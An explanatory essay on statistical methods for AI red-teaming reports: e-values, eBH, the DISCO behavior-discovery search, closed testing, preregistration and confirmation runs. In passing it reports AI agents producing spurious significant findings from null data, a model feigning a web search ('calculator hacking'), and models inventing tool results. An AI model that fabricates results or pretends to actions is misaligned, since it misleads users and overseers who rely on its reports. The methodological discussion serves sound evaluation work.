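An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the proceeds of a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model gives harmful output on at most 10% of hate attempts. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on every attempt, at odds that double the money if the output is harmful and multiply it by 8/9 if it is safe. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the money changes on average by a factor of

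0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the sceptic loses money on average. After ten attempts with four harmful outputs, the sceptic has 2⁴ × (8/9)⁶ ≈ $7.89, and 7.89 is the e-value.

Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis because fair bets rarely produce large winnings. If a bet leaves you with at most $1 on average, the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most one in 20. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

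The evaluator can multiply successive e-values, just as a gambler can stake the winnings from one bet on the next. If a second batch of hate attempts gives an e-value of 3, the combined e-value is 7.89 × 3 ≈ 23.7. Multiplying p-values doesn't give a valid p-value, because when the null hypothesis is true, the product of two independent p-values falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time. The evaluator can also decide after each batch whether to continue, because no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average. This avoids the stopping problem that raised the false-alarm rate of repeated p-values from 5% to 14%.

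An evaluator who has only a p-value can convert it to an e-value with a formula such as κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and 0.04 becomes 2.5.

### The eBH rule

In 2022 Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result eBH. With K hypotheses and a limit of α on the false discovery rate, eBH finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk), then reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. A small example with a 5% limit comes from *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025), with harm categories added here.

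| Rank k | Category | e-value | Threshold, 3/(0.05k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | Self-harm | 39 | 30 |
| 3 | Privacy | 11 | 20 |

The rule reports hate and self-harm. (The paper counts only one rejection, but 39 is clearly above 30.)

The proof starts from the fact that when eBH reports R findings, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR). A false finding adds 1/R to the false share of the list, and 1/R is at most α/K times that finding's e-value. So the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these, each with an expected e-value of at most one, so the expected false share is at most α. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values no matter how the e-values depend on one another, so eBH needs no assumption about overlapping slices.

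### Searching for patterns nobody has listed

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied eBH to the search for unknown behavior in AI models. They were looking for patterns, such as "more than 20% of the model's summaries of famous novels are over 100 words long", rather than striking examples, such as a single successful jailbreak. The null hypothesis for that pattern is that the share is 20% or less. They define a behavior discovery algorithm as one that takes a target model, a budget of B queries and a family of hypotheses, sends the model at most B queries, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects. The family can include any hypothesis a language model can phrase, so nobody has to write out the list.

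The team first tested five ways of searching without statistical control. In the simplest, self-report, the target model describes its own behavior. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over a fixed set of topics, while repeated-sample probing covers fewer topics but takes several samples for each query. In adaptive red teaming, a second model writes small batches of difficult prompts and uses the replies to write the next batch. The investigator agent does the same with larger batches and keeps a log of everything it has seen. At the end of each method, a model or a simple program selects the patterns to report.

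There were five tasks, with budgets of 400 to 900 queries:

- Word count: for which dishes does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?
- Hedging: on which topics does a model answer without hedging words?
- Cats: when does an image model favor a particular coat color?
- Handedness: when does an image model draw too many right-handed people?
- Symmetry: which patterns can a model reflect accurately across a vertical line?

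Nobody has a complete list of the true answers, so Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern by trying to replicate it. They generated 100 new queries for the pattern, ran a test, and counted it as verified if the p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the false discovery rate mainly from the number of p-values above 0.5. True null hypotheses should produce p-values above and below 0.5 equally often, so doubling that number estimates how many findings are false.

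The uncontrolled methods had average false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 1, but individual rates varied widely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran adaptive red teaming on the word-count task, the estimated rate was 0.08. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same role, it was 0.83. An evaluator who relied on the searching model's own judgment could not have told these two reports apart.

Next, the team put a wrapper around each method. The method searches with half the query budget and returns a list of hypotheses. The wrapper divides the other half equally among them, tests each on new queries, converts the p-values to e-values and applies eBH with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. With a budget of 900 queries and ten hypotheses, each hypothesis gets 45 new queries. Overall, the wrapper brought the rate down to around the limit, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the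 same total budget. On the handedness task, four of the five wrapped methods still had estimated rates between 17% and 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too badly formulated to test properly, which eBH can't fix.

### How DISCO adapts to the length of the search

The wrapper wastes evidence because eBH requires the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses. If the search tests only ten and uses three batches on each, eBH still has to use K = 30, which makes every threshold three times as high as it would be with K = 10. Evaluators can't substitute the smaller number afterwards because the proof of eBH assumes that K is constant. An agent that stops proposing hypotheses after a lucky streak would produce a small K exactly when the e-values are too high by chance.

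Madras and colleagues' algorithm, DISCO, uses the actual number but restricts what the searching agent can do and see. In each round, the agent chooses a new hypothesis or one it has tested before. DISCO sends a batch of queries, runs the test and multiplies the hypothesis's e-value by the result. It freezes a hypothesis when the e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds, and the agent cannot return to it. DISCO reports only whether an e-value is below 0.99 (in which case the agent abandons the hypothesis), between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50. The agent never sees the target model's answers, and a separate model with no memory of the search writes the queries.

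Because the agent sees so little, the exact e-value of a true null hypothesis can affect how many other hypotheses the agent tests only through these coarse bands. The average size of such an e-value, if it stays below 50, can then be calculated by simulation, and the final eBH step can be adjusted accordingly. In the version used for the experiments, the 10% limit doesn't cover runs in which a true null hypothesis reaches 50 by luck. The upper bound on the probability of such a run averaged 4.1% for the text tasks and 2.3% for the image tasks.

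The table gives the average number of verified patterns per run and the estimated false discovery rate (FDR). "Fixed-pool eBH" searches in rounds as DISCO does, but sets K to the maximum in advance. "Separate tests" reports any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, without adjusting for how many hypotheses the agent tried.

| Method | Verified, text | FDR, text | Verified, image | FDR, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
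| Adaptive red teaming | 3.14 | 0.45 | 3.65 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 0.27 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Adaptive red teaming with eBH | 2.62 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.03 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| Fixed-pool eBH | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0.00 | 6.92 | 0.01 |
| Separate tests | 7.86 | 0.01 | 5.92 | 0.01 |

DISCO found over 60% more verified patterns than fixed-pool eBH on both text and image tasks. This result combines the version described above with one that has a weaker guarantee but shows the agent exact e-values and summaries of the results. The more restricted version found more verified patterns, with 8.94 against 5.28 on text and 7.04 against 6.80 on images. Hiding the details from the agent therefore didn't hurt the search, at least on these tasks.

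The last row of the table fits the theory poorly, because separate tests did about as well as DISCO without limiting the false discovery rate. But in a simulation where real patterns were rare, separate tests exceeded the limit while DISCO stayed within it. Separate tests probably worked on the language and image tasks because so many of the agent's ideas were right. A red team probing a well-defended model should expect most of its ideas to be wrong, so a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate matters more there.

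The experiments also give little evidence that tolerating more false findings reveals many more real ones. Tightening DISCO's limit from 10% to 2.5% reduced the number of verified patterns only from 7.11 to 6.56 on text and from 6.92 to 6.65 on images. Most of the patterns were apparently strong enough to pass the stricter test.

None of the five tasks involved a harm category. If an image model favors orange cats, they appear in a large share of its pictures, so a batch of 20 is often enough to detect the bias. Harmful behavior can be much rarer. If a model gives dangerous advice on one attempt in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear even in the 100 queries of the replication check. The same models also ran the search and the check, so a mistake they made in both, such as misjudging which answers count as hedging, would look like a successful replication.

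### Shortening the list without losing the guarantee

A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list of findings. Suppose eBH returns 20 findings at a limit of 10%, two of them false, and the evaluator's summary mentions only the three that concern children. Both false findings could be among those three. Finner and Roters described in 2001 how researchers can "cheat with FDR" in this way, sometimes without meaning to. The problem is serious for red teaming because evaluators nearly always summarise their findings.

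Xu and colleagues solved it with their e-closure principle, which replaces the local tests of closed testing with an e-value for every combination of hypotheses. The simplest choice is the mean of the individual e-values. A list R qualifies at level α if, for every combination S,

e-value of S ≥ (1/α) × (share of R that belongs to S)

The right-hand share is the false share that R would have if S were exactly the set of true null hypotheses. One of the combinations is that set. Its e-value has an expected value of at most one, so the false share of any qualifying list has an expected value of at most α. The same e-value bounds the false share of every qualifying list at once, so the evaluator can choose among them after seeing everything.

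In the example with e-values of 60, 39 and 11, all three categories together qualify at 5%, because each e-value is above 20/3, each pair has a mean above 40/3, and the overall mean of 36.7 is above 20. This version, called closed eBH, therefore reports one more category than eBH. Hate alone, self-harm alone and any pair also qualify, but privacy alone doesn't, because its e-value of 11 is below 20.

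Evaluators who use the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure get much less freedom. In the closed version that Xu and colleagues analysed, the only non-empty list that qualifies is the original one, unless the procedure rejects every hypothesis. Closure helped more with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence. On a dataset with 34 hypotheses, the original procedure made six discoveries at the 5% level and the closed version made eight.

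E-closure also lets the evaluator choose the error measure after seeing the results. A list with one finding is either entirely true or entirely false, so its false discovery rate equals its probability of a false alarm. Xu and colleagues proved that if an evaluator collects all the findings that qualify on their own, the family-wise error rate of the collection is at most α. In the example, hate and self-harm qualify on their own, so the report could have an inner list of these two categories with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, and an outer list that adds privacy and limits only the expected share of false findings.

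The evaluator can also set a minimum list length, such as ten findings, before the run. They then report the closed eBH list if it has at least ten findings, and the family-wise list otherwise. Xu and colleagues suggest this because the false discovery rate may not mean much for a short list. The 5% limit then applies to the average over both outcomes, not separately to the runs that end with a short list.

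### Choosing the error level afterwards

An evaluator with e-values can also choose the level after seeing the data, as long as the e-values were not constructed for a particular level. Vovk (2026), in *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure*, gives a fast algorithm that finds the lowest level at which a list of each possible length qualifies. For the three categories, the levels are 2.8% for one finding, 2.7% for two and 3.0% for all three. An evaluator who sees these levels would surely report all three findings at 3.0%, even after planning to use 5%.

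The guarantee changes when the level depends on the data. For a level fixed in advance, the expected false share is at most that level. For a level chosen afterwards, the expected ratio of the false share to the reported level is at most one. Vovk constructed a case that shows how the two guarantees differ. Suppose a model is worse on privacy but no worse on hate. The e-value for privacy is always 100, and the e-value for hate is 2 half the time and 0 the other half. The evaluator always reports the longest list with a level of at most 25%. When the e-value for hate is 2, the list contains both categories at a level of 25%, and half of it is false. When the e-value for hate is 0, the list contains only privacy, at a level of 2%, and nothing is false.

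The ratio of the false share to the level is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it averages 1, as the theorem requires. But the average false share is 25%, while the average reported level is 13.5%. A reader who averaged the levels in this evaluator's reports would expect about half as many false findings as there are.

Choosing the level afterwards can still be useful. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, tried it on a method for finding which variables predict an outcome. The method adds an artificial copy of each variable as a control, and at a level of 20% it must report either no variables or at least five. In simulations with only three relevant variables, the original method reported nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. With a flexible level, it reported an average of 3.27 variables in those runs, at an average level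 of 31.3%. In the other 510 runs, the flexible version reported the same variables as the original, at an average level of 17.8%. The actual false discovery rate over all runs stayed below 20%.

Evaluators can't get the same freedom by rerunning a p-value method at several levels and reporting the best result. With a single true null hypothesis, the lowest level at which the test rejects is the p-value, so an evaluator who reports that level makes a false claim every time, sometimes at a level of 1% or 0.1%. The expected ratio is then infinite. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) shows that it can be infinite for Holm's method too.

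### A short list of grave harms

The false discovery rate is an average over runs, which is a weakness for red-team reports because readers usually have only one. Suppose evaluators use closed eBH at 10% in every study. Vovk's results for sequences of studies limit the probability that the average false share reaches 15%. The limit is about one in 45,000 over 1,000 studies, 34% over 100 studies, and 99% for one study. A cruder argument, dividing 10% by 15%, gives a lower limit for one study, but it is still 67%. The long-run average can reassure a genetics laboratory that screens thousands of genes every month, but not someone deciding whether to release a model on the basis of two findings, particularly since the false share of a list of two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

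The false discovery rate also gives every finding equal weight. Suppose an evaluator applies eBH at 10% to 20 slices, and the slice on weapons advice has an e-value of 12. If that were the largest e-value, it would have to reach 200 to be reported. But if 17 slices about rude or evasive replies have enormous e-values, weapons advice ranks 18th and needs only 20/(0.1 × 18) ≈ 11.1, so eBH reports it even though the evidence about weapons is no stronger. A developer could lower the threshold for a grave finding by adding slices with obvious but trivial failures to the test. With e-closure, anyone can check whether the weapons finding qualifies alone, and it doesn't if the two remaining slices have e-values near zero. A reader who sees only the list of 18 won't know that.

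Supporters of controlling the false discovery rate can answer that a false alarm about weapons does less harm than a missed failure. This argument is convincing for an internal list of leads. It is weaker for a published claim that a model has become more dangerous, because the developer may delay a release or retrain the model, and users may stop trusting it.

Their better reply is that evaluators can keep the e-values and change the error rate. Hartog and Lei studied closed testing with an e-value for each combination. For each category, they take the smallest e-value among the combinations that contain it, and report the category if this adjusted e-value is at least 1/α. When the e-value for a combination is the mean of its members' e-values, the procedure is called e-Holm. In the three-category example, the adjusted e-values are 35.5 for hate, 25 for self-harm and 11 for privacy, so an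 evaluator using e-Holm at 5% would report hate and self-harm. If the evaluator instead converted each e-value to a p-value of 1/e and used Holm's ordinary method, they would report only hate, because self-harm's p-value of 1/39 is just above the second threshold of 0.025.

The family-wise version keeps the main advantages of e-values. The evaluator can still choose the level after seeing the results, with the same guarantee about the expected ratio. The 5% limit also holds when the evaluator checks the results after every attempt, provided the e-value for every combination remains valid as data arrive.

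Hartog and Lei concede that e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. The four categories from the beginning of this section illustrate the loss. Holm's method reported hate because its p-value was 0.005. The formula κp^(κ−1) converts that p-value into an e-value of at most 13.9 for any κ, but at 5% neither eBH nor e-Holm can report anything unless some e-value reaches 20. E-values built directly from the verdicts, like the sceptic's bet, may do better than converted p-values. But an evaluator with a fixed set of prompts, one look at the results and a level chosen beforehand will usually find more with p-values. E-values are worth the loss of power when attackers keep adding attempts until they are satisfied.

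## The case for testing chosen categories on new runs

Closed testing and e-values let evaluators make valid claims from data they have already searched. Medical researchers need such methods because they can't easily recruit more patients, but a red team can often send a model another 500 prompts the same afternoon. Evaluators could therefore use the first run only to look for suspicious categories and base every published claim on attempts they make afterwards.

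Under this policy, only the second run needs a valid test. In the first, attackers can follow hunches, redraw the categories and stop whenever they like. Nobody has to write down the full list of candidate categories that closed testing requires.

### Keeping the choice away from the test

A test's 5% limit on false alarms can fail badly when someone chooses the question after seeing the data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. An evaluator who applies closed testing to a list of categories drawn up after the run makes the same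 mistake.

Evaluators can separate the choice from the test in three ways:

- **Preregistration.** The evaluator publishes or deposits the hypotheses, the tests and the planned amount of data before collecting any. The results can't influence a choice that came before them.
- **Sample splitting.** As in Heller's proposal, the evaluator explores a random part of the attempts and tests the chosen category on the rest.
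- **Fresh confirmation.** The evaluator explores the whole first run, then makes new attempts in the chosen category and tests only those.

The last two work for the same reason. If the new data are independent of the data behind the choice, then for any category whose null hypothesis is true,

P(new data reject | evaluator chose this category) = P(new data reject) ≤ 0.05

A test on new runs needs no correction for the number of categories the evaluator chose from, whether eight or a million. If the evaluator chose several categories to test, those tests need a correction for the number chosen, for example by Holm's method. Madras and colleagues used this kind of design in the wrapper around their search methods.

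New data also give a fairer estimate of the attack success rate. Suppose all eight categories have a true rate of 5% and the evaluator makes 400 attempts in each. The highest of the eight observed rates will average about 6.6%, because the evaluator is picking the category that chance raised the most. A new run in that category will average 5%.

### The price of a held-out half

Sample splitting wastes data, and it's possible to calculate how much this matters. Suppose the limit for a category is 5%, its true attack success rate is 10%, and the evaluator has 400 independent attempts in it. A one-sided test reports the category if its observed rate is above

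0.05 + z × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

where n is the number of attempts in the test and z depends on the significance level. Using all 400 attempts with a Bonferroni correction for eight candidates, the level is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, z is 2.50 and the threshold is 7.7%. The observed rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points around its true value of 10%, so by the normal approximation it exceeds the threshold about 94% of the time.

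With a held-out half, n is 200 and no correction is needed, so z is 1.645. The threshold hardly changes, at 7.5%, but the standard error grows to 2.1 points. If the first half picked the category, the test detects the harm about 88% of the time.

| Test | Attempts | Level | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, 8 candidates | 400 | 0.00625 | 94% |
| All data, 1,000 candidates | 400 | 0.00005 | 69% |
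| Held-out half, category already picked | 200 | 0.05 | 88% |
| New run of the same size, category already picked | 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

Testing on the held-out half starts to outperform the corrected test at about 36 candidates. That is well above the count for a system card with eight categories but far below the thousands of slices an automated attacker searches.

Splitting the data can also fail because the first half picks the wrong category. Suppose the evaluator takes forward only the category with the highest rate in the first half, and the other seven have true rates of exactly 5%. The first half picks the right one nearly nine times in ten, so the overall chance of detection is just under 80%, well below the corrected test's 94%. With 1,000 candidate slices, splitting beats the corrected test only if the first half picks the right slice at least 79% of the time. If the other 999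 slices have true rates of 2%, it does so about 97% of the time, and splitting is much more likely to detect the problem. If they all have true rates of 5%, at least one of them usually shows a higher first-half rate than the real problem by chance, and the evaluator would have done better to correct for 1,000 tests on the full data. Splitting is therefore best for long lists where the real problem stands out, or when nobody can say what was on the list.

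### Moving the attempts to where they are needed

Unlike splitting existing data, a new run lets the evaluator choose how many attempts each category gets. Testing eight categories with 400 attempts each takes 3,200 attempts. With the same total, an evaluator could explore all eight with 200 attempts each and divide the remaining 1,600 among the three with the highest rates. If one category has a true rate of 10% and the others 5%, that category will be among the three about 98% of the time. A test on its 533 new attempts, corrected for three categories, then detects the higher rate about 99% of the time. The overall chance of detection is about 97%, slightly better than the 94% from testing all eight equally, even though the final tests use only half the data.

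I would not expect every red team to have this flexibility.

Hiring experts to write attacks by hand costs far more than generating attacks with a program, and outside testers may lose access to the model before they can start a second run.

Discarding the first run can also be unnecessary. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) studied developers who choose the best-scoring version of a model on a set of test items, then want to know whether an update improves it. Testing both versions on new items takes two evaluations per pair of results. Reusing the old items takes one, because the chosen version already has a score on them, so 256 evaluations give 256 pairs instead of 128. Chen and Li proved that an exact one-sided McNemar test on the reused items keeps the chance of approving a worthless update at or below 5%, provided the developers fixed the update procedure before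 seeing the scores. The chosen version probably got lucky on those items, which makes it harder for the update to look better.

Reuse is safe in Chen and Li's setting because the luck behind the choice works against the claim, but when a red team picks the category where a new model looks worst, that luck favors the claim. Even in Chen and Li's setting, their two prospective experiments didn't show that reuse led to more accurate models than a well-calibrated test on new items with the same budget.

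### A registered forecast of 20 categories

OpenAI researchers have tried preregistration on a list of harm categories, though for ordinary use instead of deliberate attacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the deployment simulation that appears in the GPT-5.6 card. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2 and used its share of bad replies to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The predictions covered 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of misalignment (such as inventing tool results) or evaluation awareness. The researchers then compared the predictions with about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

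They registered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would predict the rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The second was that it would also be more accurate than predictions from Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on the nine categories where both were available. The third was that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

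For the two comparisons, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of bad replies, then averaged the difference in scores over the categories. If neither forecast is better, each category's difference is equally likely to favor either one. They therefore flipped the signs of the differences in every possible way and counted how often the average favored the simulation at least as much as the observed average did. This happened in 24 of the 512 sign patterns for nine categories, so p = 24/512 ≈ 0.047.

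The forecasts went through three stages, with these p-values:

| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, improved simulation, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error was in the registered rate for fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it made the simulation look worse, while another correction strengthened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The first hypothesis therefore has no support, and Williams and colleagues say that the second result shouldn't count as confirmatory despite its p-value of 0.047. Preregistration didn't prevent the mistakes, but without the earlier versions readers couldn't see how each change affected the result, and the second result would look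 like an ordinary success.

These tests need no correction for 20 categories because they test only the average across them, so they can't identify which categories the simulation predicts well. The average also gives most weight to common behavior. Extremism rose more than fivefold between the two models, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, but it affected the score only about one-seventieth as much as fabricated facts did. Anyone registering a test for rare and serious harms should choose a different score or test those categories separately.

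The paper's most favorable result covers disallowed-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. But the outcomes determined which cases belonged to this group, and only four of the 13 came from the GPT-5.4 forecast. The other nine came from retrospective studies of earlier releases. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

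### Looking for types of failure that nobody registered

The remaining hypothesis is closer to red teaming because it concerns failures that nobody has imagined yet. Williams and colleagues could not register categories for these in advance, so they registered the search procedure. An automated audit searches the real conversations for unfamiliar behavior, and a separate adjudication step applies written rules to determine whether that behavior is new or belongs to one of the 20 categories. The team would then write judge instructions for each approved type and count how often it occurs in the whole sample.

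The team assumed that the audit would find any failure type that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With ten such types, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. This is a Bonferroni correction over failure types that haven't been identified yet, and it works because the team fixed the maximum number of new types in advance.

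The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's conversations, which supports the hypothesis if both assumptions hold. The evidence that the audit would detect a new type is weak because it comes from one case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The audit found this behavior when the team ran it retrospectively on a simulated deployment. Even if the audit can detect new types, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a sample of this size.

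### What official guidance covers

Preregistration is entering official advice on AI evaluation, but the advice doesn't yet extend to red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. No final version appears to have followed. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks. Its practices for defining objectives and selecting benchmarks come before those for running tests and reporting results. NIST has since released another draft, open for comment until February 2027, on studies that measure how much AI improves people's abilities.

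In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes and offices from ten governments, went further. Its *Best Practice* document calls preregistration best practice and defines it as planning and approving the experiments and draft reports of results before evaluators start setting up the model. It also recommends three sets of test items that don't overlap: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result only. The Network calls reporting results from the tuning items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

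The document's scope excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, so a red team would have to adapt the advice. The suggested percentages are a rule of thumb and could be a poor fit. If an evaluator with 400 attempts in a category kept 25% for the final test, the chance of detecting a true rate of 10% would fall from 88% to 68%.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues make a more detailed proposal in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol in which evaluators register their goals, design and plan, then document any departures. The plan isn't binding, and a first cycle of evaluation can lead to new goals and a second cycle. This suits a red team that wants to explore first and register only the confirmation. A registered plan would also let readers check why developers chose some tests and whether they ran others. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards give very little information about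 either.

### When the second run differs from the first

A new run is harder to interpret if developers update the model after the first run, as OpenAI did during SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the harm then disappears, the original finding may have been a false alarm, or the update may have worked. Evaluators can tell which by keeping access to the original version and running the new attempts on both. Harm that recurs in the original version confirms the finding, and the difference between the two versions' results measures the effect of the update.

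A confirmation run should use the same system prompt, tools and filters as the first, or the evaluator should register the differences, because changes to the surrounding software can alter results even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. When they compared simulations that differed only in whether the conversations came from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, the largest error was about 2.5-fold.

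New prompts can also miss the slice that looked dangerous. Suppose attackers find that a model gives bad advice to people who mention medication while in distress, and another model writes 200 new prompts from that description. If the new prompts sound calmer, a low attack success rate is weak evidence about the original problem. Williams and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch: when they replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical prediction error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times. Random splitting avoids the mismatch, but only if the evaluator keeps close variants of a prompt in the same half. Otherwise the "new" data may contain a reworded copy of the attack that prompted the choice. Before collecting new prompts, the evaluator can define the slice and then have someone who hasn't seen the scores check that the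 prompts fit it.

Repeating the confirmation test brings back the selection problem. If an evaluator runs three independent confirmation tests at the 5% level and reports the category if any of them succeeds, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. A developer could also repeat the test until it misses a real problem. Even a properly run held-out test of 200 attempts misses a true rate of 10% about 12% of the time, so one failed confirmation is weak evidence that the category is safe. The evaluator should register the size of the confirmation run and the number of tries, and publish every result. If the number of tries isn't fixed in advance, the evaluator needs a method designed for that, such as multiplying e-values from successive runs of the same test, or online closed testing when new hypotheses keep arriving.

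## The case for reporting every category

Under closed testing, control of the false discovery rate and confirmation on new runs, the evaluator names a category as worse only if it passes a test. For the other categories, the evaluator either reports that the model is comparable to the last one or reports nothing. Under the fourth policy, the evaluator applies no threshold and publishes the number of attempts and the number of harmful outputs for every category, with an interval around each rate.

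The argument for this policy is that a missed problem can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm about self-harm may delay a release by a week while engineers look into it, whereas a real but unreported problem could reach millions of users. If a missed problem does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, any category with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being worse is worth flagging. A 5% significance threshold is set without regard to that ratio.

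### Silence is never a false alarm

Leaving out a bad category never raises the family-wise error rate, and an evaluator who reports nothing has a rate of zero. The false discovery rate is also zero in that case, because an empty list contains no false findings.

Correcting for multiple tests also makes an honest evaluator more likely to stay silent about a category that exceeds its limit. Suppose the limit for a category is 5%, its true attack success rate is 8%, and the evaluator makes 400 attempts. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level misses the problem about 19% of the time, which rises to about 42% with a Bonferroni correction for eight categories.

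Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and they treat claims of benefit differently from warnings of harm. The European medicines agency (then EMEA) required strict control of the family-wise error rate for many claims that a drug works. But according to its *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), when researchers run many tests as a "flagging device" for possible risks, adjusting for the number of tests is "counterproductive". A large difference in a serious side effect raises concern whatever its p-value. However, a safety claim on the drug's label has to meet the same standard as a claim of benefit. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (2017), a talk on the revised guideline, Benda explained that regulators want companies to show the absence of harm, which a lack of proof of harm doesn't do.

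A developer gains from reporting few bad findings from red teaming, just as a drug company gains from listing few side effects. A stricter threshold for reporting bad findings therefore helps the party already inclined to leave them out.

### Rothman's argument against adjustment

The best-known case against correcting for multiple tests is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), published in the first issue of *Epidemiology*. Rothman argued that a correction reduces false alarms only by making researchers miss more real effects. In his view, the practice rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the first explanation to consider for everything in the data. Scientists instead assume that nature follows regular laws, so he thought they should follow up surprising results and accept that some will lead nowhere.

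Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, divide the view he criticizes into two presumptions. Someone who adjusts for multiple testing must believe that all the null hypotheses could plausibly be true at once, and that nobody would want to investigate a result that chance could have produced.

Neither presumption fits a new AI model well. Retraining changes a model's behavior almost everywhere, so it is unlikely that all eight categories stayed exactly the same. Developers also do investigate results that might be luck. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it had investigated a hate score of 0.868 and found that the failures came from requests to translate disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. OpenAI found this cause by reading the conversations, and an adjusted p-value could not have revealed it.

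Rothman's first point is weaker than it looks, because modern corrections don't assume that every null hypothesis is true. Frane replied that Bonferroni's method limits false alarms whichever null hypotheses are true. Closed testing does too, because its proof works for any set of true null hypotheses. Another critic had compared adjustment to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and hearing only that some were abnormal, and Frane answered that Bonferroni's method shows which tests were abnormal. Closed testing with Simes tests sometimes produces the kind of vague answer the doctor got, as it did with "self-harm or privacy", but in addition to the categories it can identify individually.

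The point about the consequences of errors still holds, though it doesn't always support Rothman's position. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how genetics researchers spent roughly two decades testing one plausible gene at a time, and few of their findings replicated. When new technology let them test a million genetic variants at once, they adopted a threshold of 0.00000005. They have kept it, even though many real effects fail to meet it, because leads were plentiful and false ones had wasted years of work. A red team is in a similar position if it uses an automated attacker to search thousands of slices, but not if it tests eight harm categories.

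The audience matters too. Pawitan and Sjölander note that scientists can live with provisional results, while the public doesn't like being misled by false positives. Rothman's policy depends on somebody following up each lead. The developer's engineers can do that, but most readers of a system card can't run new attempts.

### What readers do with a full table

One argument for reporting every category is that publishing a full table involves no claims, so there is no need to correct for multiple comparisons. Savitz and Olshan (1998) took this position in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, during a debate among epidemiologists. They thought researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests.

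When a report lists every category, readers will look for the worst result, which is often in a small category. A British newspaper once named the hospitals with the highest and lowest death rates in England. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalyzed the figures for 152 hospital trusts and found more variation among small trusts than among large ones, which is the pattern chance would produce. Harm categories would behave the same way. If the true attack success rate is 10% everywhere, a category with 50 attempts will show 16% or more about one time in eight, while a category with 400 attempts almost never will.

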